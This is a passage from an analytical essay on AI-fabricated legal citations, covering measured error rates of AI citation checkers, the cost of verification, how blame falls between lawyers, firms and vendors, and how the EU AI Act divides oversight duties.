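New York's own guidance repeatedly calls for this evidence. One course teaches lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate" and whether that rate is acceptable. A bar report advises legal aid organisations to set their own baselines, including error rates. Court-technology experts tell judges to find or run independent tests. The state bar's AI committee told lawyers to vet tools for reliability, although it acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks were unavailable.

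Williams finds that institutions fill the gap with procedures:

- A written policy requires verification without establishing how much is enough, as in *Withers*.
- Training explains that tools have limits but cannot supply the missing measurements.
- A firm's private trial of a tool produces a result that no other firm sees and that goes out of date when the vendor updates the model.
- A specialist has no established body of research to draw on.
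- A certificate records only that a review took place.

Even official approval can mislead. When the New York courts' technology division approves a tool for staff, it has judged that the tool is technologically safe, but not whether it suits a given task.

Williams offers technology-assisted review, the software used to sort documents in e-discovery, as an example of how to do better. He identifies three features that made it measurable. The software sorts a fixed set of documents. People can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost. The legal standard is itself a rate, so a measured recall of 80% bears directly on what the court must decide. AI drafting often lacks all three. Each brief is unique, judging an argument properly can take as long as writing it, and a court will not accept a brief just because 95% of the cases it cites are real.

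Williams takes this contrast too far when he writes that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents. Researchers can measure how often a tool fabricates citations by giving it many drafting requests, as Liu and colleagues did, and Williams himself calls for benchmarks that report failure rates by task. A failure rate can't show that a particular brief is correct, but it can help a lawyer choose a tool and decide which parts of its work to check most carefully.

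### Checking a citation without an error rate

A lawyer who looks up every case doesn't need to know how often the tool invents them, because an invented case is equally easy to find whether the tool fabricates 1% of its citations or 25%. Williams concedes much of this. He calls citation checking a defined task with adequate tools, and mainly criticizes the duty to understand what AI can and cannot do. His argument is therefore strong against Comment 8 and the first half of New York's model rule, but much weaker against Florida's.

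A brief's citations share two of the features that made document review measurable: they form a fixed list, and it is easy to check whether each case exists. But the standard is stricter, because no invented case is acceptable, so checking a sample is not enough. If 5 of a brief's 100 citations are invented and the lawyer checks 20 at random, there is a 32% chance of finding none of them, and on average four remain unchecked.

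The reply works less well for the rest of the rule. Someone has to read and understand a case to confirm that it supports a point, and the experiments with physicians suggest that people sometimes accept a source that only appears to support a claim. The reviewer's own error rate therefore matters a good deal. Checking the listed citations also doesn't reveal an authority the brief should have cited but didn't.

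Looking up a case is also easy only for people with access to a good database. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 a query, and that the free American databases have gaps. Florida's rule applies equally to people without lawyers, who are least likely to have a subscription. In Canada, a free public database covers nearly all court decisions since 2001, so a tribunal there could fairly call checking whether a case exists "a simple search".

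The databases themselves need protection from fabricated cases. When Judge Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis loaded its text and added links to the citations in it, according to the UNC Law Library. They removed the text within days and now put warnings on rulings that discuss fabricated citations.

### How well machines check citations

Software could reduce the work of a full check. To test this, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and put errors into half of them. The errors included nonexistent cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false holdings. They added 300 AI-written statements of holdings, most of them wrong, and tested several AI systems on 30% of this material.

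GPT-5, with search tools and up to 30 steps for each excerpt, found the largest share of the errors, 84% (Williams gives 83% for the same study), but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, an AI agent running the newer model Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Models released since then may do better.

Most of the systems were good at finding nonexistent cases and mismatched names. They were worst at page references, where GPT-5 found only 53% of the errors, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Missing data also caused false alarms. Of 132 sound citations missing from a free database, GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. The systems also found more than ten citation mistakes that people had made in the original briefs.

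If a brief has 100 citations and 5 are bad, a checker with GPT-5's recall would find about four of the bad ones. If its misses are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one bad citation remains, which would make a signature under Florida's rule false.

The false alarms would be worse in this brief than the 41% suggests, because about a quarter of the citations in the test were bad, a far higher share than in the brief. Counting each flag as one citation, GPT-5 wrongly flagged roughly 40% of the sound ones. At that rate, it would raise about 38 false alarms in the brief, alongside the four real errors. Claude Code would raise about six false alarms but miss about two of the four bad citations.

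Demir tested whether a second model could catch the first one's mistakes. For each question, a model read a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case's holding removed, then had to choose the right holding from five. In 31% of the questions, none of the five was right and the correct answer was "none of these". On the 3,720 questions used to compare combinations of models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding 18.4% of the time.

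Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only when a much cheaper model from Perplexity chose the same option. The Perplexity model gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. This check cut wrong citations to 9.4% and added about 1% to the cost. It also gave people more work, since questions sent for review even though a correct holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

This method is better than the one Schwartz used in *Mata*, where he asked the chatbot to confirm its own inventions. But about half the time that Gemini chose a wrong holding, the second model chose the same one, so agreement between two models is far from proof. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times worse than an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person, which brought wrong citations down to about 2% or less. The questions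 were also multiple-choice, and lawyers writing real briefs don't have a short list of possible holdings to choose from.

### When checking uses up the time saved

The verification-value paradox, that checking can cancel the time AI saves, comes down to simple arithmetic:

time saved = *H* − *A* − *V*

where *H* is the time to do the job by hand, *A* the time with AI, and *V* the time spent checking the result. Suppose that the brief with 100 citations takes 20 hours by hand and 4 hours with AI. Looking up whether a case exists takes a minute and a half, and reading enough of it to confirm what it held takes ten minutes. Two of the five bad citations are to nonexistent cases, and three misdescribe real ones. The times are invented, the rows for the two AI checkers use the estimates above, and the table assumes that the lawyer recognises every error in a case she reads.

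| Check | Hours checking | Hours saved overall | Bad citations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 | 5 |
| Look up every case | 2.5 | 13.5 | 3 |
| Read what Claude Code flags | 1.5 | 14.5 | about 2 |
| Read what GPT-5 flags | 7 | 9 | about 1 |
| Read every case | 16.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

The paradox holds in the last row. A lawyer who researches by hand reads the cases along the way, and much of the time AI appears to save comes from skipping that reading. If the lawyer has to read the cases afterwards, little of the saving remains. The problem grows with the number of citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations, and reading them at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours.

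The paradox does not hold when checking is much quicker than doing the work, as when a lawyer only needs to know whether a case exists. It also does not hold when the lawyer has already read the cases and uses AI to turn her notes into prose, because she can recognise a false description without rereading the case. The middle rows show that software can preserve much of the saving, but only if the lawyer accepts one or two bad citations in the brief.

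Opinion 512 would allow a lawyer to accept a small remaining risk for some tasks if earlier tests of the tool justified it. Florida's rule and the Texas proposal make no such allowance for citations, so a lawyer who relies on AI for research may lose most of the time it saves. That gives a busy lawyer a reason to sign without reading, and the judge will usually find out only if a citation turns out to be false.

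## Who bears the loss when an AI error gets through

Under Florida's new rule, a lawyer who checks carefully but misses a case invented by AI has still made a false representation to the court, while the company behind the software has made no representation at all. Critics think duties like this shift blame from the people who build and buy AI tools to whoever is nearest the error. Defenders think the person who signs is the right one to hold responsible.

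### Blame without control

The critics' best-known phrase comes from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles because the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the warning restarted whenever a pilot began to correct the problem. The plane hit the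 water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including how the aircraft's systems gave feedback to the crew, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could disable these sensors and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, much as Rule 11 makes the signer responsible for a filing. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. Elish points out that, under this standard, only the pilot can have failed when the problem is the handover itself. Similarly, when an AI tool is sold on the understanding that lawyers will verify its output, every error that reaches a court counts as a failure to verify.

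Not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and the machine had plainly failed to do what its makers intended. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public before anyone understands its causes, when they had some sign of trouble, and when the system technically worked as designed. Elish is describing public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, although she thinks these perceptions can influence official findings.

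*Mata v. Avianca* fits this description only partly. ChatGPT produced plausible text, as its makers intended, and the lawyers publicly took the blame. But Schwartz had much more control than the pilots. He faced no contradictory alarms, and he could have asked for time to look for the cases somewhere other than ChatGPT. A missed precedent fits better, because the lawyer is responsible for a draft that shows no sign of the omission.

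A hidden fault in an AI tool, such as writing weaker briefs for one type of client, resembles the software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine. Unlike the machine's patients, who felt pain, the client bears the loss without knowing it, and perhaps nobody takes the blame.

### How a duty to check can protect a bad tool

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents, most of them laws or proposed laws, that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these documents call for. He also argued that requiring oversight itself causes harm, because it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt and then puts the blame on frontline staff.

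The people who sell or adopt a tool can praise it for outperforming humans and, when it fails, blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted an algorithm as objective and precise, but responded to criticism by calling it only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and a detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible.

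His argument is strongest when the people checking the tool's output did not choose the tool and cannot reliably catch its errors, and when the duty to check replaces a decision about whether the tool is good enough. The Detroit case meets all three conditions fairly well. A solo lawyer who subscribes to a chatbot does not meet the first, because she chose the tool herself. An associate whose firm expects her to use a particular product is closer to the Detroit investigators.

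Much of Green's evidence also comes from predictive tools, such as those that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A judge can't check such a prediction the way a lawyer can look up a case.

Green would make institutions justify a tool before they adopt it. A government agency would have to show in writing that the tool suits the decision and provide experimental evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the tool's use, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it.

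This would be hard to apply to thousands of law firms that each buy their own software, but the New York courts' internal policy on general-purpose AI is a step in that direction. It bars court staff from using such tools for legal research, while lawyers who file in the same courts may use them if they check the results.

### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

Defenders of penalising the lawyer argue that she chose to rely on the tool, her client is paying for her judgment, she can easily check a citation, and the court can find her. The vendor may be harder to identify, since most orders against lawyers do not name the tool. If judges had to divide the fault between lawyer and software before penalising anyone, a dispute over one false citation could become a trial about how a language model works.

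To decide where a duty belongs, economists who study law often ask who could have avoided the harm at the least cost, a test associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Let *c* be the cost of a precaution per brief, *p* the share of briefs that contain the error, and *s* the share of those errors that the precaution prevents. Then

cost of preventing one error = *c* ÷ (*p* × *s*)

The figures below are invented. They assume that 5% of briefs contain each kind of error and that a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour.

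| Error | Precaution | Cost per brief | Errors prevented | Cost per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Lawyer looks up 20 citations by hand | $150 | 100% | $3,000 |
| Invented case | Lawyer runs citation-checking software | $5 | 90% | $111 |
| Invented case | Vendor builds a check into the tool | $1 | 90% | $22 |
| Missed authority | Generalist repeats the research | $2,400 | 80% | $60,000 |
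| Missed authority | Specialist reads the draft | $75 | 60% | $2,500 |
| Missed authority | Vendor tests and improves the tool's searches | $5 | 50% | $200 |

The defenders are right that the signer can cheaply keep an invented case out of a filing. The vendor may be able to do so even more cheaply, because it can spread the cost of one system over all its customers. But that doesn't justify excusing the signer, because the lawyer knows what she is about to file, while the maker of a general chatbot does not know which answers will end up in court. Her precaution is worth taking at $111 per error even if the harm is modest, since answering a false brief can easily take an opponent several hours.

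For a missed authority, the answer depends on who is using the tool. The generalist's precaution costs 24 times as much per error as the specialist's, so a duty that is reasonable for the specialist is harsh for the generalist. The generalist could avoid the expense by asking a specialist to read the draft or by turning down the case. The ordinary duty to be competent in the relevant area of law already supports doing so. The vendor's figure looks best but is the least certain, because a vendor can't know which facts of a client's case make a particular precedent important.

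A hidden fault reverses the defenders' argument. In the earlier example of a tool that recommends settlement too often, detecting the skew took about 190 recommendations. At an hour each, reviewing them would cost a solo lawyer $57,000. If a vendor with 10,000 customers spent the same amount on one test, it would cost $5.70 per customer. A rule that blamed the lawyer for missing this fault would punish her for something she could not reasonably have found.

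The person who answers to the court doesn't have to bear the whole loss. A judge could penalise a lawyer for signing a filing that cites an invented case, and leave her to recover some of the money from the AI vendor. The opposing party would have someone to pursue, and the vendor would have a financial reason to improve the tool.

### Where the money goes

Vendors' contracts can largely block that kind of recovery. OpenAI's terms for individual users that took effect in December 2024 required users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A lawyer paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, while the median payment in the American orders against lawyers was $3,000. Large firms may be able to negotiate better terms.

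The opponent and the judge never agreed to those terms, but an outsider who sues a developer faces other obstacles. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT summarised a lawsuit for a journalist and falsely said the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. The journalist also soon found that the claim was false and did not publish it, so the host suffered no loss.

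This was one trial court's defamation decision, and it does not settle what a developer owes someone who loses money because of an invented precedent. But it shows how telling users to check can help protect the developer, as Green fears.

Malpractice insurance spreads some losses across the profession. Policies generally cover clients' claims for negligent work but exclude fines and sanctions. A lawyer fined for citing an invented case therefore usually pays the fine herself, but her insurer may pay if she misses a precedent and her client loses the case as a result. Insurance thus weakens the financial incentive to check for missed precedents, the kind of error that is hardest to catch.

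Insurers could restore some of that threat by charging more to firms that cannot show how they check AI work. Unlike a judge, an insurer can review a firm's practices before anything goes wrong. But insurers care only about errors that lead to claims, and clients rarely sue over an omission they don't know about.

Clients are in a weak position. When courts award legal fees over AI errors, the money goes to the other side, as it did in the e-discovery cases. A client who sues for malpractice has to prove that the malpractice caused the loss, and may not be paid in full even after winning. Arleesha Wilson, the suspended Ohio lawyer, still owed money to a couple who had won a malpractice award against her.

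### Signers, juniors and local counsel

When several lawyers work on a filing, courts look mainly at who signed it and who failed to read it, and less at who chose the tool or set the deadline.

A lawyer from another state often works with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practice in the court who helps file the papers. A Delaware magistrate judge found that a local counsel and his two colleagues had broken the rules of professional conduct, but spared the local counsel a fine, according to Law360. The local counsel had accepted responsibility for the errors even though he received the brief late.

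Leniency is fair to someone who had little time to review the filing. But one reason to require local counsel is to give the judge a lawyer who knows the court and can vouch for the filing. If late delivery is a good excuse, the lead lawyers can weaken that check by finishing late.

Under Rule 11, except in exceptional circumstances, a law firm shares responsibility for violations by its lawyers and staff, as the firm in *Mata* did. A partner who signs a junior's draft cannot shift responsibility for it back to the junior, and trying to may make matters worse, as it probably did for Crabill, the Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern.

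These rules protect juniors from some court penalties, but they do not prevent a firm from dismissing an associate over an error when others chose the tool and set the deadline. Such dismissals seldom appear in court records, so the published cases probably understate how much blame juniors bear.

Firms have sometimes escaped penalties too. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware state court penalised the lawyer responsible but not his firm, which had an AI policy. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where the firm also had a policy, the judge ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI tools, as Williams notes. If judges come to treat a written policy as a reason to spare the firm, the policy will protect the people who chose the tool, whether or not the policy catches any errors. That would be close to what Green describes. The lawyer penalised in *Leiske* is a poor example of a powerless user, though,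 because he led the firm's AI subcommittee.

### People without lawyers

The argument for blaming the signer is weakest for people who represent themselves. Nobody pays them for their legal judgment, and few subscribe to a good legal database. They chose the tool, but often from very few alternatives. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans don't get enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems, and notes that an AI model may be the only help available.

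People without lawyers are also using AI more. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints that Williams cites, the share of text that detection software flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. The software makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate. AI can make a confused complaint readable, but some judges say it improves how these filings are organised without improving the arguments. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

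New York's general rule on signatures covers every party, and where a judge has adopted the new model rule, a tenant fighting an eviction has the same duty to review AI output as the landlord's lawyer. Williams calls this kind of arrangement a "misallocation" because it gives the work of evaluating AI to the people least able to do it.

Excusing people without lawyers entirely would leave their opponents to answer invented cases without compensation, and some of those opponents have no lawyer either. On the least-cost test, the court may be best placed to prevent this error. It could run every citation through a checker when someone files a paper, at a few dollars each, and let the person correct the filing before anyone has to respond. This would catch invented cases but do little for someone who has misunderstood the law.

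### How the European Union divides the work

The American rules on signing do not cover the vendor. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on both the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Three of its articles concern the competence of the people in charge.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
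|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Makers and professional users of AI systems | Take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI | Weakened |
| 14, human oversight | Makers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Delayed, same wording |
| 26, users' duties | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Give oversight to people who can do it | Delayed, same wording |

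*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the maker to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must confirm a match before the user acts on it. This check might have helped in a case like Detroit's, but national or EU law can exempt the police from it as disproportionate.

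*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The organisation must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the maker and the authorities and stop using the system.

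The overseers in Elish's and Green's examples often lacked authority and support. Comment 8 mentions neither, and a law firm could satisfy Florida's signing rule without giving a junior lawyer any power to reject the firm's software.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think the division is flawed. The maker has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the user's organisation, where workload and training can also contribute to it. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on the system requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and often nobody knows. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both maker and user accountable. The trial in which AI-trained physicians received flawed advice lends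 some support to Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about awareness.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. In July 2026, less than a month before the main deadline, lawmakers postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive uses, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Commission may also limit Article 14 for some of those products where other safety law gives equivalent protection.

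Article 4 changed more. It had required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The new text requires organisations only to "take measures to support the development" of that understanding, not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union explained that the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies, and did not suit every organisation.

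Florida had tightened its signing rule a month earlier. Both changes moved away from requiring people to understand AI, but Florida replaced that requirement with a duty to get citations right, while the EU added no comparable duty for the output of ordinary AI tools.

Most drafting software for lawyers probably counts as an ordinary tool. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not software that helps a private lawyer write a brief. A European law firm that uses such software therefore has the weakened duty under Article 4 and whatever duties its national courts and professional rules impose.

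The AI Act also does little to compensate victims directly, because it relies mainly on regulators and fines. A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss. Under the directive, a patient injured by a defective diagnostic tool could claim against its maker, but a client who lost a lawsuit because a drafting tool missed a precedent could not.
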